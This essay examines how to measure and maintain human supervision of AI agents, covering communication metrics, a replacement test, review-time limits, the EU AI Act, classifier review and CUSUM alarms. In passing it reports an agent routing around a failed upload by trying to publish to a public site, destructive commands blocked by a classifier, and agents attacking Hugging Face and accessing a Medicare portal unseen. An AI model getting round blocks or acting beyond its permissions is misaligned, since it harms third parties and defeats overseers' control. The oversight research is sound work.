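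The third experiment is the most relevant to supervision because the pilot itself sometimes failed. Teams flew ten missions over two sessions. Sometimes a screen lost information, and at other times the pilot misunderstood the situation or failed to anticipate what its teammates needed. In the last mission, after a simulated cyber-attack, the pilot flew to a known threat while claiming otherwise.

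Over the missions, teams' communication with the pilot improved as measured by the anticipation ratio, which rose because they volunteered more information and asked for less. They also overcame more of the screen failures. But they overcame fewer of the pilot's own failures and handled the cyber-attack poorly, though some of the later failures may have been harder, and the attack came in the most demanding mission.

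### Applying the measures to an agent

It makes sense to calculate a separate anticipation ratio for each direction of communication between a supervisor and an agent. One divides the supervisor's unprompted guidance by the agent's clarifying questions, and the other divides the agent's unprompted reports by the supervisor's requests for status.

Suppose that in one session the supervisor gives 12 pieces of unprompted guidance and the agent asks four questions, a ratio of 3. The agent also sends 60 unprompted reports and the supervisor asks for status three times, a ratio of 20. The first ratio is better evidence about the supervisor's working model, because a supervisor who warns the agent about a locked database before it gets there has probably anticipated what it was going to do. But this ratio also falls when the task gets harder, since Claude Code, for one, asks for clarification more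 often on complex tasks. It also omits guidance the supervisor put in a standing instructions file months ago, unless someone counts that too.

Status requests are as ambiguous as log checks, although their wording may help in interpreting them. "What are you doing?" suggests the supervisor has lost track of the run, while "Have you backed up the table yet?" suggests the supervisor expects a risky step.

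The other measures have rough equivalents:

| Measure | Version for a supervisor and an agent | Tested with an artificial teammate? |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation ratio | Unprompted guidance against clarifying questions; unprompted reports against status requests | The underlying counts, in the aircraft simulator |
| CAST | Remove a tool or change a requirement during a run and record who notices, tells and acts | Overcoming obstacles, in the aircraft simulator |
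| Determinism | Repeated sequences of supervisor and agent actions | Timing of messages, in the aircraft simulator |
| Entropy of team states | Variety in what the supervisor and agent are doing at the same time | In the aircraft simulator |
| Prediction error | Surprise at who acts next, given the usual pattern | No |

Butchibabu's *Anticipatory communication strategies for human robot team coordination* extended the idea of anticipatory communication to teams of people and robots. Working in such a team still differs from supervision, in which one party is supposed to be able to stop the other.

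A poor score may also reflect the agent more than the supervisor. Demir and colleagues found that one team member, in this case the pilot, can change how the others communicate, an effect they call entrainment. If an agent never volunteers information, its supervisor may gradually stop volunteering it too. To separate the agent's influence from the supervisor's own habits, a tester could have the same supervisor work with two agents that differ in how much they report.

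### What doesn't carry over

In a human team, volunteering information takes effort, so someone who does it has probably thought about what a teammate needs. An agent can produce messages with almost no effort. If the agent in the example above sent 120 reports instead of 60, its ratio would double to 40 even if the new reports repeated the old ones. The supervisor might be worse off. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024) warns that the volume of data from autonomous systems can overwhelm people, and *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) notes that AI systems can give all information equal attention, whereas people can't.

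Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, suggests a stricter way of counting. An exchange counts as evidence of team cognition only if it contains task-relevant information, someone takes that information up, and it helps to change the team's understanding, plans or coordination. An agent's report would then count if, for example, the supervisor changed an instruction because of it. Unfortunately, this also excludes a report that correctly reassures the supervisor that nothing needs to change.

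The roles are unequal too. The aircraft team can't do its job if the navigator sends no targets, but an agent usually carries on when its supervisor says nothing. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, do not treat AI agents as people's peers, partly because agents may have goals that serve their designers instead of the team. A developer who wants fewer interruptions may make the agent ask fewer questions, which would raise the supervisor's anticipation ratio without any change in the supervisor. The software also imposes much of the turn-taking. If the agent repeatedly requests permission and the supervisor answers each time, determinism is 100% however carelessly the supervisor answers.

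A team can also communicate smoothly while sharing an error. The Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with the tanker Sola TS in 2018. Josten thinks the frigate's bridge team may have settled on a wrong picture of the situation and then interacted in ways that kept confirming it. Such a team could have overlapping knowledge and orderly conversation, and so score well on the measures from both theories.

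The same could happen if a supervisor and an agent both believe that a production database is a test copy. The supervisor volunteers helpful instructions, the agent reports each step, and neither needs to ask anything. Comparing their beliefs would show perfect agreement, and the supervisor would predict the agent's next command correctly. A CAST test could expose the problem. The tester would recreate the situation in a harmless copy of the system, put a clue such as a real customer's name in the agent's output, and record whether the supervisor noticed it and stopped the run.

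## When supervision becomes nominal

A supervisor who notices a real customer's name in the agent's output still has to stop the run before the agent changes the database. If they are too late, or the stop button doesn't work, the result is the same as if they had noticed nothing. One test that follows from the definition of nominal supervision is to replace the supervisor with a script that approves everything and check whether the outcome changes.

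### The replacement test

A tester can run this test in a safe copy of the system. The supervisor handles a session as usual. The tester then resets the copy to its starting state, keeps the original instructions, and runs the agent again with the script in the supervisor's place. Agents vary from run to run, so each version needs several runs. The tester compares the results, such as which files are missing and which messages went out.

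In this invented example, the agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful.

| | Script | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 0 | 30 |
| Harmful requests refused | 0 | 4 |
| Refused, but the agent did the same harm another way | – | 1 |
| Harmful outcomes | 10 | 7 |

The supervisor prevented three harmful outcomes. The approval log alone would suggest four, because it doesn't show that the agent got round one of the refusals. Agents do look for other routes when something blocks them. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. (An automated check stopped it.)

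The tester should count the harm prevented and the useful work lost separately, because a supervisor who refuses everything would also change nearly every outcome. The session also has to include something worth refusing, since an excellent supervisor and the script may produce the same results when the agent does nothing wrong.

Most supervisors would do better than the script. Even the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of the planted commands, all of which the script would have approved. Supervision is probably more often nominal for particular kinds of action than for all of them. For example, a supervisor who reads every deletion but approves every network request without looking affects only the deletions.

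### What has to be true for the outcome to change

Suppose an agent is about to delete the only backup of a database. The supervisor can make a difference only if refusing would prevent the deletion. They must also know enough to see that the deletion is wrong, be able to concentrate and act on their decision, and want to prevent it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive much the same four conditions from what a person needs in order to reduce risk, and argue that oversight is effective if and only if the supervisor meets all four.

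| Condition | An example of how it fails with an agent |
|---|---|
| Causal power | The stop button closes the display, but commands already sent keep running |
| Epistemic access (relevant knowledge) | The prompt shows the command, but not that the database is live |
| Self-control | After three uneventful hours, the supervisor's mind has wandered |
| Fitting intentions | The supervisor's bonus depends on the number of finished tasks |

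A working model of the agent is only part of epistemic access. The supervisor also needs to know what state the system is in, how they can intervene, and what each intervention would do.

On causal power, Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a procedure in which nobody considers the person's decision, and distinguish them from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line. A supervisor who would lose six hours of work by stopping an agent still has causal power, though they may be reluctant to use it. Manheim and Homewood write in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that an automated process gains a "veneer of human oversight" when people are employed to approve decisions the system has in effect already made.

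Having no real choice also affects how people see their own role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that users who lack the authority or resources to supervise agents may still become "moral crumple zones", held responsible for failures that others caused.

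Fitting intentions are the hardest condition to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs. It accepts that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but suggests that making the work satisfying could at least make good intentions more likely.

The replacement test and the four conditions can give different results. Someone who refuses half of all requests at random will prevent some harm despite knowing nothing about the agent, while someone who meets all four conditions may have no harm to prevent. The conditions are more useful for finding out why supervision has failed, but only the replacement test gives a number. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" to meet the conditions, because it depends on the context.

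### How many agents one person can review

Sterz and colleagues do not list time as a separate condition. They treat time pressure as something that weakens epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power. For someone who supervises several agents, time may be the easiest limit to calculate. Suppose five agents each take 12 consequential actions an hour, and a proper review takes 90 seconds:

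5 × 12 × 90 seconds = 5,400 seconds = 90 minutes of review per hour

Even without a break, the supervisor can properly review only 40 of the 60 actions. To get through all 60, they have to cut each review to a minute, however conscientious they are and however well they understand the agents.

A supervisor with enough time each hour to review every action may still review some late, because several may need attention at once. The next table assumes that actions arrive at random and that the agents keep working while actions await review.

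| Agents | Review needed per hour | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 minutes | 19 seconds |
| 2 | 36 minutes | 68 seconds |
| 3 | 54 minutes | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 4 | 72 minutes | Keeps growing |
| 5 | 90 minutes | Keeps growing |

With three agents, the supervisor has six minutes an hour to spare, yet the average action waits nearly seven minutes for review. If the agents can act without approval, many actions will have taken effect before the supervisor sees them.

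Researchers who study how one person can control several robots use a related calculation. A robot's neglect time is how long it can work acceptably without attention, and its interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it when it does need attention. The number of robots one person can manage is called the fan-out:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent works for five minutes and then stops for a 90-second review, the fan-out is 300 / 90 + 1 = 4.3, where the 1 counts the agent under review. One person could therefore manage four agents. This is more than the three agents in the table because these agents stop and wait, so they take fewer actions per hour. With a fifth agent, each would spend about a minute of every cycle waiting for the supervisor. An employer who sees idle agents may well press for faster reviews.

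The formula assumes that all agents have the same neglect and interaction times, don't affect one another, and need attention at different moments, and that switching between them takes no time. The last assumption is especially doubtful. If the supervisor needs a minute to catch up on a run before each review, the interaction time rises to 150 seconds and the fan-out falls to 3.

Neglect time is also harder to establish for an AI agent than for many robots. A robot that needs help may visibly stop, whereas an agent can make a mistake and carry on for an hour. An hour of work also takes longer to review than five minutes. If review time grows in proportion, the fan-out stays at 4.3 however long the agents can work alone. The formula gives 41 agents per person for agents that work for an hour at a time, but only if each review still takes 90 seconds. It therefore gives at best an upper limit,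 and applying it to AI agents is an extrapolation.

### Noticing, understanding and acting in time

To stop a bad action, the supervisor has to do three things within the intervention window:

Time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ intervention window

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and lists too little time to react as one way to lose control.

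Suppose an agent starts copying customer records to the wrong server, and the copy takes two minutes. The supervisor needs 60 seconds to understand the problem and 10 to stop the copy, so they have to notice within 50 seconds. If they look at this agent once every five minutes, the chance of looking in time is 50 / 300, or 17%. If the software held every such transfer for ten minutes before starting it, they would have enough time even in the worst case, where noticing, understanding and stopping it takes 370 seconds. A permission prompt holds the action until the supervisor responds, but only some actions trigger a prompt.

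Some systems leave a supervisor no useful time to intervene. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which works too fast for anyone to supervise. They also argue that supervising a language model's changes to complex software in real time isn't meaningful, because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will do. This argument seems too strong for an obvious error such as a deleted backup, but fair for a change that causes trouble weeks later. Richard and colleagues add that when agents delegate work to other agents, less time passes between a failure and its consequences.

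Supervisors can take far longer to notice what an agent has done than the time they have to intervene. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. In June, OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September.

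In both cases, OpenAI learned of the agents' actions too late to intervene. This shows that observation was missing, but it doesn't prove that anyone had lost a working model of the agents. We can't tell from the dates how well OpenAI's staff would have predicted the agents' actions beforehand.

### What supervisors have to answer for

A supervisor may have the power, knowledge and time to refuse an action and still see little reason to check it. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 people to test whether employees become complacent when they aren't held accountable for checking an AI system's output. In the first experiment, participants played employees of a marketing agency and accepted or rejected four AI-written social media posts. Two posts contained errors, one claiming that a shop was open around the clock and the other promising free shipping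 on every order. Some participants read that they had to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look.

Participants who felt less accountable scored higher for complacency, and the more complacent ones were more likely to accept the two wrong posts. Complacency made no significant difference to whether people accepted the two correct posts. Once Le and Kunz controlled for complacency, accountability had no significant effect of its own on what people accepted. They measured complacency but did not manipulate it, so something else, such as boredom with the study, could have made people both complacent and careless. Accountability and prior experience with AI together explained only about 7% of the variation in complacency.

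In later experiments, low accountability was most strongly associated with complacency when participants had a complex task and read that they also had several urgent jobs to do. The link was not significant in the other three combinations of complexity and workload. Among participants who depended on a team, the complacent ones were less willing to check the AI system's output, but this link was absent among those who worked alone. This could matter when several people supervise the same agents and each assumes that someone else is checking.

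The last experiment compared people who would be judged on following the company's procedure with people who would be judged on the result. More complacent people tended to rely more on wrong output, but only in the first group. An employer who only checks that supervisors have completed an approval form may therefore be encouraging this reliance. However, judging supervisors by results works poorly when harm is rare, because someone who approves everything can have a perfect record for months. Le and Kunz tested single pieces of AI output in fictional jobs, although one experiment gave a retail task to 160 participants who all worked in retail. It is unknown how far the results apply to people who supervise agents.

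Accountability can also discourage refusals. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must report every override may let a bad output pass because they doubt they can justify rejecting it. If refusing an agent's request means ten minutes of paperwork and approving it means none, a tired supervisor has a reason to approve. An organisation could instead ask supervisors to explain a random sample of their approvals and refusals.

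Output targets create a similar pressure. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that productivity targets and time pressure push officials to accept outputs routinely instead of scrutinising them, until review becomes "procedural theater". The opinion piece draws partly on his own experiments, in which people tended to rely more over time on AI assistance designed for immediate efficiency, and those who relied on it became less able to detect even obvious errors. The evidence from workplaces is less clear. At the software company that set out to double its merged pull requests, researchers found less human review but no sign that more bad code was getting through.

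*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors select completed pieces of AI research, such as a change to how a company trains a model, and require the people who directed the work and accepted its results to explain it without help from AI. Those people could answer as a group, since one person rarely understands everything. If their understanding fell short, the auditors could delay the affected research, subject to appeal. The paper's prediction that this would give staff a reason to understand more is plausible, but the paper does not test it. The audits would measure people's understanding of the research, which is different from a working model of the agent.

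### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal duties. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

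- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An ordinary coding agent would usually not be classed as high-risk.

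These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 sets no minimum review time or catch rate, and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. The supervisor with five agents could have good training, a clear display and a working stop button, and still have 90 minutes of review to do every hour. Sterz and colleagues, who analysed the text shortly before its formal adoption, found that it covers the supervisor's causal power, epistemic access and self-control but includes little about intentions. They consider it too vague to determine whether oversight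 is effective in a particular case, which leaves much of that judgement to technical standards and the courts.

A commentary in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, criticises laws like the AI Act for requiring oversight without making the capacity for it operational. This is slightly unfair to the Act, since Article 26 does mention competence, authority and support, but the Act provides no way to check whether they are enough. Established testing methods may not help much either. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices for testing and evaluating systems, but did not assess supervision because measuring it requires studies of people, which their collection did not include.

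### Redesigning the work or using classifiers

If nobody can properly review 60 actions an hour, employers can change the supervisor's work or let software do some of the reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues emphasise changing the work. They suggest that supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, answer questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments, and regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also suggest that employers schedule breaks, split long jobs into shifts and remove output targets that discourage scrutiny.

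The case for this approach depends on failures that nobody has foreseen. A person who knows the work well may recognise one, but that knowledge tends to fade in people who only watch. A software classifier that sorts actions into safe and risky ones may block a bad command, but it doesn't keep anyone able to take over. Several of the proposed measures, including breaks and audits, also work even if tired people don't notice that they are tired.

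The main weakness is that recording a view takes time. If it takes 30 seconds per action, doing it for all 60 actions adds half an hour to the 90 minutes of review that already exceeded the time available. Supervisors could do it for only a few actions, and someone would have to decide which. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested their package of measures in an experiment, and they acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

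Anthropic instead has a classifier handle routine checks in Claude Code by default. This leaves people more time to review the agent's plans, which users already scrutinise more closely than permission prompts. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps on several subscription plans.

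This division of work fits into an hour much more easily. If each of five agents produces one plan and one high-stakes change per hour, and each takes four minutes to review, the supervisor needs 40 minutes. In the experiment with planted commands, the classifier also blocked the same share late in a session as early on. Inside Anthropic, it blocked commands from Claude that would have killed processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and shut down training jobs that were using hundreds of processors. Once the commands had started, a person would have had to act very quickly to prevent that. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier before and after Anthropic strengthened it, using synthetic attacks that included some Anthropic had never seen. The share it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

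Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model grade sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, the rates across all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would look slightly worse. People who choose auto mode may also give the agent different tasks. Anthropic has the same commercial interest in these results as in those of its experiment.

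Even if the classifier works as well as Anthropic reports, the supervisor sees less of the agent as the classifier handles more routine actions, and may become less prepared to judge a high-stakes change. Reading the plan helps only as far as the agent follows it, and the supervisor may never see an action that the classifier wrongly allows.

The two approaches overlap more than this suggests. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for matters that need no judgement, and limits within which an agent can act without approval. They and Anthropic differ mainly over how much else a supervisor needs in order to judge important decisions well. To compare the approaches, researchers could have one group of supervisors review only plans and high-stakes changes, and another group review the same decisions plus a random sample of routine actions. After a few months, both groups would take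 the replacement test on high-stakes changes, some of them harmful. If the second group prevented no more harm than the first, there would be little reason to keep people reading routine actions.

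## Turning the measurements into a warning

An organisation can't wait several months to find out whether a supervisor still understands an agent, so it has to rely on measurements from ordinary work and decide how bad they must get before someone acts.

### Four explanations for similar figures

In the running example, a supervisor with accurate forecasts averages 1.16 bits of surprise, while one who has the wrong idea of what the agent usually does averages 2.06 bits. But a change in the agent could cause almost the same rise. If the agent began running the tests, editing a file and deleting a file equally often, a supervisor who kept the old forecasts of 70%, 20% and 10% would average 2.05 bits, of which 1.58 would come from the agent's own variability.

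Other measurements help to identify the cause:

| | Prediction score | Planted errors | Review time | Transfer from agent to supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lost model** | Poor, even after the supervisor has caught up on the run | Still catches obvious ones | Longer, or very short if the supervisor has given up | Low, or tied to superficial cues |
| **Lapse of attention** | Poor, but recovers after a break and a look at the log | Misses even obvious ones | Short, however large the change | Low, even when something goes wrong |
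| **Changed agent** | Worse for all its supervisors at about the same time | Same as before | Normal at first, then longer | Same as before, or higher |
| **Justified reliance** | Near the best possible, including on consequential steps | Catches them at the usual rate | Short for routine actions, longer for unusual ones | Low in quiet sessions, higher when there is a problem |

These patterns are inferences from how each measure works, and researchers would still need to test them on supervisors whose condition they knew by other means. Two problems can also occur together, such as when an update arrives while the supervisor is already tired.

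The approval log alone can't distinguish justified reliance from a lapse of attention, because both produce quick approvals and little transfer. A few prediction probes and planted errors could distinguish them. When the agent changes, its supervisors are also left with outdated models, but the organisation then needs to inform all of them instead of retraining one.

### Adding up small surprises

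One badly predicted action means little, because even an informed supervisor is sometimes surprised. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method for noticing when scores have become slightly worse on average. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control. After each probe, the software updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

Here xₜ is the latest surprise, μ₀ is the supervisor's usual average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good predictions doesn't offset a later decline. The software raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h.

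In the running example, μ₀ is 1.16 bits, k is 0.45 and h is 4. Each probe therefore adds the surprise minus 1.61. A supervisor who has lost their working model might produce this record:

| Probe | Surprise (bits) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.32 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 2.32 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 2.32 | 4.18 (alarm) |

The allowance is half of the 0.90-bit rise the organisation wants to detect. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, derives this choice by comparing how probable the scores are with and without the rise. If scores follow a bell curve, a score is evidence of the rise only if it is closer to the new average than to the old one, which here means above 1.61.

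Once the supervisor's average is 2.06 bits, the total grows by 2.06 − 1.61 = 0.45 per probe. If we ignore noise, it reaches the threshold after 4 / 0.45, or about nine probes. *Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection* (2024) gives the same rule, threshold divided by average growth, for high thresholds. The average is also about nine when we include the random variation in this example. Nine probes take nearly two working weeks at one a day, or two days at five a day.

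When the method uses surprise, a single answer can trigger an alarm. If a supervisor gives an action a 1% chance and the agent takes it, the surprise is 6.64 bits and the total rises by 5.03, which is enough on its own. The alarm is useful if the supervisor had wrongly ruled out a common action. If the action really does occur 1% of the time, the forecast was accurate and the alarm is false. Testers could limit how much one answer adds to the total, but they would then react more slowly to supervisors who have ruled out something dangerous.

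### Most alarms may be false

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but delays detection. The software company SAS publishes tables of this trade-off for scores that follow a bell curve. The figures below use an allowance of half a standard deviation and a decline of one standard deviation. The last two columns apply them to an invented organisation in which 100 supervisors answer 100 probes each per quarter, and one of them loses their working model early enough to be detected.

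| Threshold (standard deviations) | Probes between false alarms | Probes to detect the decline | False alarms per quarter | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 85 | 1% |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 30 | 3% |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 11 | 9% |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 4 | 20% |

Even with the highest of these thresholds, four alarms in five are false, because so few supervisors have a problem. Raising the threshold is still worthwhile, since going from 3 to 6 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and adds only six probes to the delay. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a mathematical reason for this drop in false alarms. When the method sums log-likelihood ratios, the average time to a false alarm is at least eʰ, so it grows at least exponentially with the threshold h.

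Small declines take much longer to detect. With a threshold of 4, detecting a decline of half a standard deviation takes about 27 probes on average.

In the running example, false alarms come about once in 100 probes, compared with once in 335 in the SAS figures, even though the example's threshold of 4 bits is also close to four standard deviations. At that rate, the invented organisation would have about 100 false alarms a quarter. The rate is higher partly because surprise doesn't follow a bell curve, since most of an informed supervisor's scores are low and a few are very high. An organisation should therefore simulate a threshold with its own supervisors' past scores before choosing it.

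A cleverer algorithm probably wouldn't help much. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the cumulative sum is exactly optimal by one standard measure, the worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms, if we know how the scores behave before and after the change. More frequent or better-chosen probes would help, and so would a second check after each alarm. With a threshold of 4, a second check that confirmed 80% of real problems and 10% of false alarms would reduce the 31 alarms to about four and raise the share that are real from 3% to 21%.

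An alarm is also more likely to be real when problems are more common. If 20 of the 100 supervisors lost their working model after an update, a threshold of 4 would give about 24 false alarms and 20 real ones.

### Whose average counts as normal

The usual average, μ₀, should come from the same supervisor working with the same agent, and estimating it takes time. After 20 probes, the estimate in the running example could easily be 0.2 bits too low, enough to remove nearly half the allowance and cause many more false alarms.

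Difficult work can look like a decline in the supervisor's understanding of the agent. If debugging normally produces 2 bits of surprise per probe, a supervisor who spends a week on it will set off an alarm after about ten probes, even if their understanding hasn't changed. Hospitals face the same problem when they monitor surgeons. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes charts that compare each outcome with what was expected given the risk. The software could similarly subtract the average surprise for each kind of task from the surprise measured on each probe.

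Whether a person looks competent can depend on which chart is used. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* describes a surgeon whose operating times stayed within the limits on a classical chart. On a chart designed to follow individual performance, the same surgeon crossed the upper limit four times in 134 operations.

A supervisor who has misunderstood the agent from the start will have a personal average of 2.06 bits, and software that compares the supervisor only with that average will never detect the problem. So the organisation also has to compare each supervisor with a skilled newcomer and with the best possible score.

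After an update to the agent, the old average no longer applies. The ordinary cumulative sum assumes that performance starts out acceptable and steady. Garfjeld Roberts (2022), in *Letter in response to Tarallo et al 2022*, objects to using it on trainee surgeons because they can't be assumed competent at the start. A learning-curve version assumes the opposite and signals when someone has become good enough. *Quantitative and individualized assessment of the learning curve in preoperative planning* applied this version to two trainees learning to plan hip replacements. It treated a 15% failure rate as acceptable and 30% as unacceptable, and its settings came from simulated series of 120 procedures.

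This version would suit supervisors whose agent has just changed, because they must show that they understand the new behaviour. But a series of 120 probes takes 24 working days at five a day. If the agent changes every four weeks, some supervisors would never qualify before the next update.

### Gaming and surveillance

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Supervisors who need longer review times can leave the approval prompt open while doing something else. If they need to show more checking, they can open the log without reading it, and they can warn each other about that week's planted errors.

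Prediction scores are harder to fake, because supervisors do best on average by reporting what they believe. But supervisors can still raise their scores by choosing easy tasks, or by giving the agent such rigid instructions that anyone could predict it. A prize for the best scorer would also remove the incentive to report honestly, because an average supervisor has little chance of winning with honest forecasts and may do better by claiming near-certainty and hoping to be right.

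Combining measures makes them harder to game. A supervisor might leave a prompt open to look attentive, for example, but that would not help them catch a planted error. Combining measures also means recording more of what people do at work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such monitoring despite the surveillance risk, but do not settle how to balance the two. An organisation could at least show supervisors their own results first, keep the scores out of pay decisions, delete old records and avoid eye tracking unless cheaper measures fail.

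Removing every consequence may also be a mistake, because people who felt less accountable in Le and Kunz's experiments were more complacent. A reasonable compromise is to use the scores only to decide when supervisors need a break or practice, though an alarm that costs a supervisor a shift's pay will still feel like a punishment.

### When to take back control

An organisation can also restrict an agent because of the agent's own recent mistakes, without waiting for the supervisor's scores to fall. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested whether earlier incidents help to predict later ones. They used Hawkes models, in which each incident temporarily changes the rate of further incidents. A simple version is:

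λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the usual rate, α is the jump after an incident at time tᵢ, and β determines how quickly the jump fades. For example, an agent might normally have 0.1 incidents an hour. If an incident raises the rate by 0.4 and the jump halves every hour, the rate is 0.5 just after the incident, 0.3 an hour later and 0.15 after three hours.

Yan and colleagues tested their models on 78 recorded coding-agent sessions that they hadn't used for fitting. These sessions contained 52 incidents. Including the history of incidents improved predictions of their timing by about 0.28 bits per incident (90% interval 0.08 to 0.49). History also helped predict failures in a second set of 950 task runs. The researchers call the analyses exploratory, and their labels for the coding incidents are provisional.

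They then trained software, in a simulation, to decide when a person should take over and when the agent should resume. This worked better than leaving either one permanently in charge. When the agent started in control, the person had control 74% of the time if incidents triggered each other strongly and 1% if they did so weakly. Raising the person's fixed cost from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level cut the person's share of time in control from 76% to 14%.

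These results do not directly apply to a supervisor who has lost a working model of the agent's behaviour. The simulation assumed that the person was reliable, that checking reduced further incidents, and that everyone learned of incidents promptly. If the alarm is about the supervisor, it may be safer to pause the agent or bring in a colleague who understands it.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

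**Reducing the agent's autonomy** limits the harm it can do but doesn't by itself teach the supervisor anything. Margondai and colleagues argue that people who resume control need time, less incoming information and deliberate practice. Returning to step-by-step approval gives them more prompts, which may make recovery harder. Supervising fewer agents for a while would fit this advice better. Their paper is theoretical and has no data on whether supervisors predict an agent better afterwards.

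Margondai and colleagues also distinguish attention, which can recover within a session, from underlying competence, which fades over weeks to years and takes sustained practice to rebuild. On this view, a break may be enough after a lapse of attention but not after the loss of a working model.

**Replaying recent decisions** seems the most direct remedy. The software turns the agent's recent actions into prediction probes, so the supervisor learns from each answer. Popowski and colleagues' participants learned to predict some ranking algorithms in a similar way, but this doesn't show that supervisors can recover their understanding of an agent. A tester should measure any improvement on new decisions, since the supervisor may just remember the replayed ones.

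**Announcing changes in behaviour** has indirect support from Narayanan and Feigh's disaster-relief experiment, in which explaining the agents' inconsistencies helped. But participants received the explanation while learning the task, and the experiment didn't test whether it could correct a supervisor's outdated model of an agent. A useful announcement would describe what the agent now does differently, such as editing configuration files without asking, rather than report a higher benchmark score.

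Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors as one measure against fatigue. They offer no evidence that rotation restores supervisors' ability to predict the agent's behaviour, and it could easily make predictions worse if the replacement has never worked with that agent. Rotating people among agents they already know would reduce that risk.

**Requiring supervisors to state their view before seeing the agent's proposal** is meant to stop the proposal from influencing their judgement. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it improves prediction. The stated view concerns what the agent should do, so the software would also have to ask what the supervisor expects the agent to do. Each important decision would then also serve as a prediction probe.

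**Practising with deliberate disruptions**, known as perturbation training, has the best experimental support of the six, though only in human teams and for a different outcome. Trainers disrupt the team's usual coordination, for example by unexpectedly cutting a communication link. Gorman and colleagues describe an experiment that compared this method with cross-training and with training in fixed procedures.

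| Training | Routine tasks | Novel tasks | Shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Joint best | Best | Less than cross-training |
| Cross-training | Joint best | Worse than perturbation | Most |
| Fixed procedures | Worst | Worst | Less than cross-training |

Gorman and colleagues credit more flexible interaction for the success of the teams that coped best with novelty, which were not the teams that had gained the most shared knowledge. Disrupting an agent's run, say by making a tool fail, might likewise prepare a supervisor to respond without improving their ability to predict the agent. The tester could time how long the supervisor takes to regain control, and separately ask them to predict what the agent will do.

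Margondai and colleagues argue that responsibility should return to a person only after that person has demonstrated restored capacity. A supervisor could requalify using new probes and the learning-curve version of the cumulative sum.

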